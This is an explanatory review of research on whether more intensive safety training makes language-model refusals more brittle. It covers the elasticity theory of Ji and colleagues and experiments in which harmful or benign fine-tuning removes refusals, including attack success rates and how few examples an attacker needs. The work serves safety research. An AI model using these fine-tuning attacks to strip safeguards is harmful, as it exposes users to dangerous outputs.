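# Whether more intensive safety training makes learned behaviors more brittle

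## What brittleness means and how it is measured

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of general text, then train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests. Safety training is the part of this further training that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave well. Training the model again often undoes its effects. A customer who adapts the model to a new task, or an attacker who trains it on harmful examples, can end up with a model that answers requests it used to refuse.

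It is an open question whether more safety training, an obvious remedy for brittleness, helps. Some researchers suspect that heavier training makes the behavior narrower and easier to reverse, but some experiments have found the opposite. The disagreement arises partly because "more training" can mean more examples or more passes over the same ones, and because a behavior can be brittle in some ways but not others.

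### From pre-training to a refusal

In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The resulting model continues text rather than holding a conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B, which completes a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006 with the right name and then continues with fragments of web text. A model at this stage has no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

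All training after this point is called post-training, and it is short by comparison. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, the pre-training stages took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9 days, including repeated runs to choose settings, and safety was only one of its goals.

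Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. For safety, the example is a harmful request followed by a refusal. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and for SFT it is

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the example answer | the prompt and the answer so far).

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and if the probability is 0.99, it adds 0.01. The gradient is the direction of change in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that raises the loss fastest. Each gradient step uses a batch of examples and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, by an amount that the learning rate scales. An epoch is one pass through all the examples. Because the loss flattens as the model fits its examples better, late steps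 tend to move the weights less than early ones, and doubling the number of steps seldom doubles the change in the weights.

A model trained only on refusals would soon refuse everything, so developers mix in ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the mixture as α times the loss on harmful prompts plus (1 − α) times the loss on benign ones. A larger α favors safety and may reduce usefulness.

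Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes next in many recipes. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and needs no separate reward model. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen earlier copy of the model. To teach refusals, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) used a system prompt to make its own SFT model refuse, and took that refusal as the preferred answer. The full dataset had over 100,000 pairs, covering writing and instruction following as well as safety, and the model trained on it for one epoch.

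In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is the expected reward minus β times a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

Suppose a trained model refuses a certain request with probability 0.99, where the earlier model refused with probability 0.5. The KL divergence of the trained model from the earlier one is 0.64, but in the other direction it is 1.61, so a study that reports a KL distance has to give the direction. In the objective above, the penalty keeps the model near its starting point while the reward pulls it away.

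### What later fine-tuning does to refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues set off this line of work in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two models that already had extensive safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. Training on ten examples raised the share of replies with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. This training cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps for Llama.

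Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models less safe, though by less than harmful data did. After one epoch on Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further.

Later studies have mostly confirmed both results. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites seven more studies of fine-tuning on harmful or benign data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the benign case to models that take speech and sound, where the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusals) rose from single digits to as high as 87%. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that safety fell in every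 combination of two open models and two benign datasets. It fell far less when they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, so most of the damage came from the new content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which became slightly safer. OpenAI fine-tunes that model on its own servers, and Fraser and colleagues suspect hidden safeguards, so the clean evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

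### Several meanings of "more" and of "brittle"

The dose of safety training is how much of it a model received, and there are at least five ways to measure it. Developers set four of these directly: the number of examples, the number of epochs, the number of gradient steps, and the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. The fifth is the distance the model has moved from its base, measured in KL divergence or in the weights. This distance is an outcome of training, and it can differ widely between two runs with the same number of steps.

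Changing the number of safety examples can also change the number of training steps. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on 256 safety examples and another on about 10,000, each for five epochs in batches of 20. The first copy received roughly 65 steps and the second 2,500. Training on the 256 examples for about 195 epochs would have matched the larger run in steps but with far fewer distinct examples, so any difference in results could not have been attributed to the number of steps. Fraser and colleagues warn of the same problem in the fine-tuning that follows safety training, where a larger dataset at a fixed number of epochs also means more steps.

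Some evidence suggests that the distance a model moves during training matters. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which a model's loss of old skills closely tracked the KL distance between the trained model and its starting point (R² = 0.96). Those experiments concern the effect of new training on old abilities, so they do not establish whether the distance covered during safety training predicts how fast that training will reverse.

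"Brittle" can mean three things. A model's refusals may fail after adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker with the weights trains the model on harmful examples to remove them. They may weaken after benign fine-tuning, such as when a business customer trains the model with no harmful intent. Or they may fail without any further training when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form, which any user can try. A change in training that helps with one of these weaknesses may not help with the others.

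### Measuring the loss

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing:

ASR = (answers that a judge labels unsafe) / (all harmful test prompts).

The judge is nearly always another language model, and the measured rate depends on its rule for which answers count. Qi and colleagues count only answers given the worst of five grades. Guo and colleagues count every answer that GPT-4o mini labels unsafe, and Fraser and colleagues count every request that the model fulfils, even if the answer is weak. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the useful comparisons are within a single study.

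Even within one study, the result depends on what the researcher computes from the rates. In an invented example, a lightly trained model has an ASR of 10% before an attack and 50% after it, while a heavily trained model goes from 1% to 45%. For simplicity, both rates rise in a straight line over 100 steps of fine-tuning.

| Measure (all figures invented) | Light training | Heavy training | More durable |
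|---|---|---|---|
| ASR after the attack | 50% | 45% | Heavy |
| Points lost | 40 | 44 | Light |
| Share of earlier refusals lost | 44% | 44% | Neither |
| Rise in log-odds | 2.2 | 4.4 | Light |
| Speed of loss, points per step | 0.40 | 0.44 | Light |
| Steps until ASR reaches 30% | 50 | 66 | Heavy |

The log-odds of a rate p is log(p / (1 − p)). This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 33% to 50%. The heavily trained model loses more points, and loses them faster, but it ends safer and takes longer to become dangerous, so a paper could correctly report either result.

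The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the ASR after a realistic attack, or the number of steps an attacker needs. Someone testing whether heavy training creates a stronger pull back toward the old behavior needs to know how fast that behavior returns, and has to allow for the fact that an ASR starting at 1% has more room to rise. Measuring speed takes several readings during fine-tuning, because an early reading alone can miss differences that appear later. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the same benign tasks with six different training objectives. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens the models were about equally easy to jailbreak, but by 200,000 to 400,000 tokens they differed widely, with vulnerability rising most steeply under plain SFT and DPO.

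Results also vary by chance. In the worst case that Fraser and colleagues found, the same model, trained on the same data for four epochs, fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) and 82% with another. If two amounts of training are compared using one run each, a gap of a few points is weak evidence that the amount of training made a difference.

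### Why a control is needed

Later fine-tuning may also increase the unwanted behavior in a model that never had the safety training. In that case, part of the apparent relapse is unrelated to the safety training.

The clearest demonstration concerns a behavior other than refusal. Language models often switch to a wrong answer because the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the hint. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) applied four versions of this training to two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study then fine-tuned both the trained models and the originals on benign instructions for 125 steps.

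One of the four methods, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's internal activations. On questions that Gemma could answer correctly without a hint, ACT cut the share on which a wrong hint won from 49.0% to 24.1%. After the benign fine-tuning it was back up to 33.0%, so about 36% of the improvement had gone. But the original Gemma had risen too, from 49.0% to 58.9%. That is 9.9 points, against 8.9 for the trained model. Gupta and colleagues define relapse as

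(trained model after − trained model before) / (original model before − trained model before),

and then subtract the original model's own rise, divided by the same amount. Before the subtraction, the four methods on Gemma had lost between 19% and 45% of their gains. Afterward the figures ran from −8% to +3%, all within seed noise of zero.

On Llama, the control did not remove all of the relapse. ACT kept a relapse of 16%, which was positive in all three seeds, though its interval includes zero. The choice of scale mattered here too, since in log-odds a different method, which started from only 4.2%, had the largest rise on Llama. With three seeds the intervals are wide, so a result "within noise of zero" is compatible with a modest real relapse. The adjustment was also exploratory, not planned in advance. Still, the trained Gemma models viewed alone would have made the training look brittle,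 and comparison with the original model does not support that conclusion.

The same models show that training can be much more brittle in one sense than in another. On Gemma, the effect of ACT held up under further fine-tuning about as well as expected from the control. But ACT removed 92% of hint-following when the hint was at the start of the prompt, as it had been in training, and only 9% when the hint was at the end.

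### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that, for a given kind of safety training, a larger dose makes the learned behavior more brittle, so that later training reverses it sooner or further. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* summarizes the elasticity explanation, in which pre-training data so outweigh the data from later training that a model quickly reverts toward its pre-trained behavior once fine-tuning disturbs it. Other proposed causes are a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply; overoptimization, where training against an imperfect measure continues until true quality falls; and changes in plasticity, which is how readily a network learns from further training.

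One rival view is that more safety training makes behaviors less brittle, because more examples cover more kinds of request and a later attacker has more training to undo. Another is that the amount of training matters less than its content, method and timing. *Similar Models Learn Differently (2026)* offers some support for the second view. In its experiment, copies of a model were trained on either web text or safety text for the final 500 million tokens of pre-training, then went through the same SFT. Identical reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles then eroded refusals far less in the copy trained on safety text.

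Guo and colleagues compared training on 256 and about 10,000 safety examples, which is a first test of all three views. As a control, they put the developers' released models through the same fine-tuning with no extra safety training. Before this fine-tuning, the released models had an ASR of 6% to 7%, and both of the further-trained versions had an ASR of 0%. Each figure below is the ASR after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples.

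| Model, benign data and method | No extra safety training | 256 examples | About 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca, all weights | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly, all weights | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca, all weights | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Dolly, all weights | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca, LoRA | 2.4% | 24.5% | 11.0% |
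| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca, LoRA | 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

(Dolly is another set of everyday instructions. LoRA is fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.)

The larger dose did better than the smaller one in five of the six rows, which favors the view that the dose protects. Yet in five of the six rows, the models with 256 extra examples started safer than those with none and ended up less safe, which is the sort of result the hypothesis predicts. Several of the gaps are no larger than the seed-to-seed spread that Fraser and colleagues measured in their own models. Of the gaps between the two doses, only the 26-point one in the first row is well above that spread. The larger set drew its requests from a public collection of harmful prompts, with refusals written by GPT-4o, while the smaller consisted of what Guo and colleagues call "safety augmentation"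 samples. The two sets may therefore differ in kind as well as in size, so the third view also remains possible.

An experiment could distinguish between these views by varying the dose of safety training, measured in a single unit, over a wide range while keeping the kind of data and the training method fixed. The trained models and an untreated one would then go through the same fine-tuning, with several seeds for each dose and the attack success rate (ASR) measured at each step. Heavily trained models should reach a given ASR in fewer steps than lightly trained ones if more intensive training makes behaviors brittle, and in more steps if it protects them. If the dose matters less than the kind of training, the ASR curves for different doses should lie close together and separate only when the data or the method changes.

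## The elasticity experiments, in which heavier safety training reversed faster

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to this design in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, and the result favors the hypothesis. They trained copies of a model on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, then trained each copy on bad behavior. Copies that had seen more good examples behaved better before the bad training and worse after it. The researchers attribute this to elasticity, a tendency of language models to return to the behavior they learned in pre-training once further training disturbs them. Elasticity includes resistance, a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and rebound, a post-trained model's return toward that distribution. They say rebound is faster the more deeply the model has been aligned (trained toward wanted behavior). The paper won a best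 paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025.

### A language model as a compressor

The theory starts from an equivalence between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding turns any model that predicts the next token into a compressor. It encodes a token to which the model gave probability p in −log₂ p bits, so a token at 0.5 takes one bit and a token at 0.99 takes about 0.014. The total for a text is the training loss in a different unit. Lowering a model's loss on a dataset therefore compresses that dataset into fewer bits, and Ji and colleagues use the compression rate (compressed length divided by original length) as a stand-in for the loss.

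The paper's idealized model treats text as strings of 0s and 1s and arranges all the responses in a dataset as a tree. Each response is a path from the root to a leaf, and the leaf's weight is the probability of that response. A finite network can learn the tree only down to some depth, so the model cuts the tree off there and encodes what remains with Huffman coding, a standard scheme that gives frequent items short codes.

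Elasticity comes from the way this compressor handles several datasets. It compresses them jointly, with a single tree in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

p(response) = Σ |Dᵢ| pᵢ(response) / Σ |Dᵢ|.

Suppose half of the answers in an alignment set are one particular refusal, which never occurs in a pre-training set 1,000 times as large. In the alignment set alone, that refusal has a probability of 0.5 and takes one bit to encode. In the two sets combined, its probability is about 0.0005 and it takes 11 bits.

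### The elasticity theorem

The theorem concerns three datasets: a large pre-training set D1, a smaller alignment set D2, and a still smaller set D3 for later fine-tuning, which Ji and colleagues call the perturbation. Two ratios describe their sizes. The first, k = |D1|/|D2|, is much greater than 1, and l = |D3|/|D2| is much less than 1. The compression rates on D1 and D2 are γ₁ and γ₂, with a constant subtracted from each to make them comparable, and a lower rate is better. As the perturbation grows,

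dγ₂/dl = Θ(−k · dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl < 0 and dγ₂/dl > 0.

The symbol Θ means the two sides have the same order of magnitude. The model gets better at compressing the pre-training data and worse at compressing the alignment data, and it gets worse by about k times as much as it improves on the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning harms alignment far more than it harms what the model learned in pre-training, "potentially by orders of magnitude".

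They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Both springs feel the same force, so the stiff one stretches less, and stiffness times stretch comes to the same number for each. In the analogy, the size of a dataset is the stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset is the stretch:

F ∝ |D1| · ΔKL₁ = |D2| · ΔKL₂.

The alignment set is the soft spring, and nearly all of the stretch happens there.

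### The test of resistance

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues checked whether undoing training is easier than continuing it. They gave a pre-trained model one epoch of SFT, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data, and had each checkpoint answer a set of held-out prompts. Forward training trains an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers, and inverse training does the reverse. They compared the training loss in the two directions, with a lower loss meaning easier learning.

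The experiment used three Llama models and three datasets: Alpaca, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and BeaverTails (conversations with safe and unsafe answers). Each cell below gives the inverse loss, then the forward loss.

| Model and data | Checkpoints 1 and 2 | Checkpoints 2 and 3 | Checkpoints 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Alpaca | 0.159 / 0.202 | 0.195 / 0.214 | 0.167 / 0.235 |
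| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 0.254 / 0.257 | 0.227 / 0.323 | 0.234 / 0.259 |
| Llama2-13B, BeaverTails | 0.242 / 0.244 | 0.232 / 0.233 | 0.246 / 0.261 |

The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096, which is unlikely to be chance. But the two directions differ in the training text as well as the starting model. If later checkpoints write more varied answers, which are harder to predict, the forward loss would be higher even without any resistance. A further test on Llama2-7B, which used KL divergence instead of loss, partly addresses this concern. Inverse training again gave lower values, for example 0.28 against 0.46 for the first two checkpoints.

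Resistance by itself would make all safety training, light or heavy, somewhat easier to undo than to extend, so we can infer little from it about the effect of heavier training.

### The test of rebound

The rebound test directly varies the number of positive examples used in training. Ji and colleagues used SFT to train copies of two pre-trained models, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples. They then trained the copies on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative ones. In the first of two tasks, the model continues an IMDb film review from its first two to eight tokens. The positive examples are favorable reviews, and a classifier measures the share of continuations that are favorable. The second task uses safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails as the positive and negative examples. Another model scores the safety of each reply, and the result is the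 average score, not an attack success rate.

Ji and colleagues report that copies with more positive training scored higher at first, dropped faster over the first negative examples and ended lower, so the curves cross. A crossing is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than a faster drop alone, because a model that starts higher can drop faster and still end up safer. The size of the crossing is unclear, because the paper presents it in a plot and the text doesn't give values, the number of seeds or a margin of error. Given the spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found, a small crossing could be due to chance.

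In a second version of the test, Ji and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far safe training had moved each copy from its base model. They then trained the copy on unsafe data until that distance fell below 0.01, and counted how many unsafe examples this took.

| Safe examples | Llama2-7B: distance from base | Llama2-7B: unsafe examples to return | Gemma-2B: distance from base | Gemma-2B: unsafe examples to return |
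|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 961 | 0.18 | 923 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 844 | 0.21 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 801 | 0.24 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 729 | 0.25 | 598 |

Ten times as much safe training moved Llama about 29% further from its base, but returning it took 24% fewer unsafe examples. For Gemma the figures were 39% further and 35% fewer. Averaged over the whole return, each unsafe example moved the heavily trained copies back 1.7 times as far for Llama and 2.2 times as far for Gemma. This is the paper's best evidence for the hypothesis, because the heavily trained copies needed fewer examples to return despite starting further away. The paper reports no seeds here either. But if the amount of safe training had no effect, the chance of the four counts falling in this exact order for both models would be about 1 in 576.

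The effect is small compared with the tenfold increase in safety training. Undoing 1,000 safe examples took nearly a thousand unsafe ones, while undoing 10,000 took a few hundred. An attacker would need about 230 to 325 fewer examples against the most heavily trained copies, which makes little difference to someone who already has a dataset of that kind.

Safety drops faster after heavy safety training partly because an SFT example changes a model more when the model gives its answer a low probability. Heavy safety training makes unsafe answers less probable, so the first unsafe examples have a larger effect. But this alone can't make the heavily trained copy fall below the lightly trained one. If only the current level of behavior mattered, the heavily trained copy would fall to the level where the lightly trained copy began and then follow the same path, a little behind it. If it does fall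 below, the two copies must also differ in some other way.

Elasticity could explain this difference, but so could familiarity with the data. A model trained on 10,000 favorable film reviews has also learned a lot about film reviews in general, which should help it learn unfavorable ones. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones afterward, but both explanations predict that. The KL result fits elasticity better, because a model that kept its knowledge of the format would stay some distance from its base model.

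Two controls would help separate these explanations. The first is an untreated model under the same attack. The test lacks this comparison because its smallest positive set has 1,000 examples, and the same comparison explained most of the apparent relapse in the consistency-training experiments. The second is a run that holds either the number of examples or the number of steps fixed. If every copy trained for the same number of epochs, the copies with more examples also took more steps, and either difference could have caused the rebound.

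Ji and colleagues also repeated the review task on Llama2-7B with four other training methods: DPO, two similar preference methods called KTO and SimPO, and PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The rebound appeared each time. They cite this on the project page at Peking University as evidence that the phenomenon persists across alignment methods. In these runs, though, SFT still supplied the positive training, and the other methods only reversed it. The results therefore show that rebound does not depend on how an attacker trains the model, but they leave open whether more safety training with DPO or reinforcement learning would make refusals easier to reverse.

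### Larger models and longer pre-training

If elasticity comes from pre-training, models with more pre-training should rebound more strongly. Ji and colleagues tested this by comparing Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the larger models' performance fell faster over the first negative examples and more slowly afterward. They saw the same trend when they used DPO for the negative training. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed elasticity in a run on film reviews.

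The experiments on the amount of pre-training used TinyLlama, a small model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its pre-training. Across the checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, more pre-training led to a faster initial fall and a slower later one. Checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same trend. Negative examples hardly changed the model's output at 0.1 trillion tokens, but the effect was clear at 0.5 trillion.

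These trends fit elasticity, but they would also appear if stronger models learned faster from a few hundred examples. For instance, the model at the 0.1 trillion token checkpoint barely responds to negative examples, which may mean that it has little to rebound to or just that it is a poor learner. The slower decline later on is also ambiguous, since any score falls more slowly as it approaches its floor. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, 2025) offers another reason that long pre-training could affect the results, because it makes the weights more sensitive to any change.

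### What the theorem implies about dose

The rebound experiment and the theorem seem to conflict. According to the theorem, the change on each dataset is inversely proportional to its size. Applied to the alignment set, this suggests that a model trained on a larger set should lose less of its alignment, but the experiment found that it lost more. Ji and colleagues rely on this reading of the theorem when they advise making the amounts of data for different alignment goals as similar as possible, so that goals with less data do not suffer.

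The formulas in the paper's appendix settle what the theorem implies. They give

dγ₁/dl = −αc / (k(k + 1)(α − 1)),

where α and c are the parameters of a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution that Ji and colleagues assume for the weights of the leaves. The factor αc/(α − 1) is the mean of that distribution, which their definitions set to 1. The rate of change on the pre-training data is therefore −1/(k(k + 1)), and the rate on the alignment data, k times as large and opposite in sign, is 1/(k + 1). Multiplying by l gives the total loss on the alignment data:

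(|D3| / |D2|) × |D2| / (|D1| + |D2|) = |D3| / (|D1| + |D2|).

The size of the alignment set cancels except in the sum in the denominator, where it is much smaller than the pre-training set's. In the invented example below, the pre-training set has 1,000,000 items and the perturbation has 100.

| Quantity | Alignment set of 1,000 | Alignment set of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1,000 | 100 |
| l | 0.1 | 0.01 |
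| Gain on pre-training data | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |
| Loss on alignment data | 0.0000999 | 0.0000990 |
| Loss divided by gain | 1,000 | 100 |

According to the theorem, the amount of alignment data should make almost no difference to how much is lost, since a tenfold larger alignment set loses only about 1% less. The ratio of loss to gain falls from 1,000 to 100 only because the gain on the pre-training data is ten times as large. In the spring analogy, the same perturbation exerts ten times the force on a soft spring that is ten times as stiff, so the spring stretches by about the same amount. The theorem therefore neither contradicts nor predicts the result of the rebound experiment.

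The TinyLlama result also conflicts with the same formula. The loss on the alignment data, |D3|/(|D1| + |D2|), shrinks as the pre-training set grows. Going from 2 to 3 trillion tokens should cut it by a third, but in the experiment the aligned models deteriorated faster. Ji and colleagues present the result as consistent with the theorem, and the ratio of loss to gain does increase with more pre-training.

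The signs in the theorem are also less secure than the ratio. Both rates rose in an earlier version of the proof, but γ₁ falls in the revised version. This result depends on a step in the appendix that replaces kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁ in a denominator because k is large. The dropped term is as large as the result that remains, and keeping it preserves the ratio of k but reverses both signs. For example, if each response is either 0.5 or 1.5 times as common as average, independently in each dataset, and k = 10, then γ₁ rises by 0.002 per unit of l and γ₂ falls by 0.020, so the perturbation slightly helps the alignment data. This happens because the perturbation has nothing in common with either dataset. Adding it evens out a mixture that is mostly pre-training data, and a more even mixture suits the alignment data better.

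The version of the theorem on the Peking University page avoids the problem. It assumes the pre-training data already contain text resembling the alignment set and text resembling the perturbation, which is realistic for a web crawl. Under this assumption the stated signs do follow, and the size of the alignment set still cancels out.

A larger gap between any version of the theorem and real fine-tuning is that a joint compressor weighs every token equally, regardless of the order of training. Ten thousand examples of 100 tokens each come to a million tokens, or one three-millionth of TinyLlama's pre-training data. A safety set of that size, or the attack on it, would hardly affect a joint compressor. Both affect actual training, because gradient steps on recent data move the weights a good deal, whatever came before. The theorem also requires a perturbation much smaller than the alignment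 set, but the test applied up to 2,000 negative examples to copies that had seen 1,000 positive ones. The case for rebound therefore rests on the experiments, with little support from the proof.

### Limits and later evidence

Ji and colleagues say the main theoretical limit of their work is that it assumes a Pareto distribution. They say that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pre-training and alignment, and that they cannot yet specify how much data it takes for elasticity to appear. Most of their models have 7 billion parameters or fewer. They also train on few examples compared with a developer, whose post-training may use more than 100,000, and they start from a raw pre-trained model instead of one that already follows instructions.

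Later work offers partial support for a pull toward pre-training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two released chat models on benign instructions from the Dolly dataset. They ranked 15,000 examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example pushes the weights to change, and compared training on the top 3,000 with training on 3,000 from the middle of the ranking. The high-gradient examples left Llama 3.1 8B closer to its pre-trained version (a KL divergence of 0.51 against 0.68) and further from its aligned version (0.14 against 0.06). They also damaged safety more, with an attack success rate of 15.1% against 4.9%. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

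Harmless data can evidently move a chat model back toward its base, but it is less clear that a special force causes this. Bach and colleagues also compared the direction of the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pre-trained ones. In the last layer, the gradients of high-gradient examples matched that direction slightly better than those of the other examples, with a similarity of 0.119 against 0.104 in one set of Qwen's weights and 0.104 against 0.102 in one set of Llama's. They found no difference in the middle layers, and they call this support preliminary. They did not vary the amount of safety training, so the experiment does not replicate the rebound result.

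The comparison by Guo and colleagues varies the amount of safety training and, unlike the rebound test, mostly favors the larger amount. The two experiments differ in several ways at once. Guo and colleagues began with models that already refused harmful requests, while Ji and colleagues began with raw ones. After the safety training, Guo and colleagues trained on 100 benign examples, while Ji and colleagues used up to 2,000 harmful ones. More safety training could plausibly protect a model against incidental damage from ordinary data and still be easier to reverse with data that directly contradict it.

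## Experiments in which narrow data mattered and duration did not

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested the effects of the length and variety of safety training separately in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Their models quickly returned to their old behavior regardless of how many steps of safety training they had received, but models trained on a narrow set of refusals lost their safe behavior faster than models trained on a varied set. However, models that had received longer safety training relearned the safe behavior faster after losing it.

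### The alignment score and two forces

Huang and colleagues define the alignment score S as the chance that a model gives an aligned answer to a prompt drawn at random:

S = average over prompts x of Σ π(y | x), summed over the aligned answers y.

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. A judge decides which answers count as aligned, so S can measure safety, a positive tone or misbehavior. When the prompts are harmful and the judge checks for safety, S is one minus the attack success rate.

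The simplest case is a model whose whole answer is one token. The network gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. If a training step on one token leaves the logits of other tokens alone, which the paper calls an identity kernel, SFT raises the logit of token i by

η(pᵢ − πᵢ),

where η is the learning rate, pᵢ is the token's share of the training data and πᵢ is the model's current probability for it. Tokens that are more common in the data than in the model's own answers go up, and the rest go down.

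Let a be the model's chance of giving an aligned answer. Token i makes up a share uᵢ of the aligned answers and a share vᵢ of the others. For a small step, the softmax then gives

change in S = η · a(1 − a) · [Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)pᵢ − aΣuᵢ² + (1 − a)Σvᵢ²].

The first term in the brackets, the driving force, is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers. The other two terms are the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current answers. The sum Σuᵢ² measures how concentrated the aligned answers are on a few tokens, so a strongly aligned model with narrow answers has a strongly negative rebound force. The gating factor outside the brackets, a(1 − a), is the probability of an aligned answer times the probability of a non-aligned one. It is largest at a = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the model becomes fully aligned or fully misaligned.

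The rebound force acts only during training, because the two forces are halves of a single update. They cancel if the new data match the model's own answers exactly. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model lost much less safety when they trained it on its own answers.

The rebound force pushes the model away from whatever it currently does. The formula by itself can explain why a trained behavior is easy to dislodge, but not why the model should end up back where it started. In the elasticity account, by contrast, the model moves toward its pre-training distribution. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that reversion follows a persistent direction that early training sets.

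### One refusal opening against ten

Suppose a model gives an aligned answer with probability a = 0.95. If the model is narrow, one refusal opening has 0.9 of the aligned probability and ten others have 0.01 each, so Σuᵢ² = 0.81 + 0.001 = 0.811. If it is varied, ten openings have 0.1 each, and the sum is 0.10. Multiplying these sums by a gives 0.77 and 0.095 for the main part of the rebound force. They differ because SFT lowers each logit in proportion to the token's probability, so a single dominant opening takes nearly all of the downward push, while ten equal openings take about a tenth of it each.

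Suppose also that the model's unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten openings, and that an attacker trains on exactly those. The bracketed term is −0.865 for the narrow model and −0.19 for the varied one. The gating factor is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the first step changes S by −0.041η and −0.009η respectively. The table repeats this invented example for other starting points.

| Chance of an aligned answer | Gating factor | First change in S, narrow refusals | First change in S, varied refusals |
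|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.114η | −0.025η |
| 95% | 0.0475 | −0.041η | −0.009η |
| 99% | 0.0099 | −0.0089η | −0.0020η |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | −0.0009η | −0.0002η |

A model that is almost fully aligned loses very little alignment at first. For the narrow model, the first step reduces alignment about one forty-fifth as much when starting at 99.9% as when starting at 95%. This protection is temporary because the gating factor grows as alignment falls, which speeds up the loss.

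On the log-odds scale the gating factor cancels, so the bracketed part of the formula alone gives the speed of loss. In the same example, training the narrow model from a 95% to a 99.9% chance of refusing increases that speed by only 5%, but more than doubles the log-odds distance to 50%, from 2.9 to 6.9. If extra training only makes refusals more likely, it should therefore delay their loss. Narrowness has a much larger effect on speed, since the narrow model initially loses log-odds 4.6 times as fast as the varied one.

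Extra training could still do harm by making the answers narrower, but only until they match the data, because SFT then stops changing the model. If the shorter runs already come close to that point, the choice of data should matter more than further steps, which is roughly what the experiments found.

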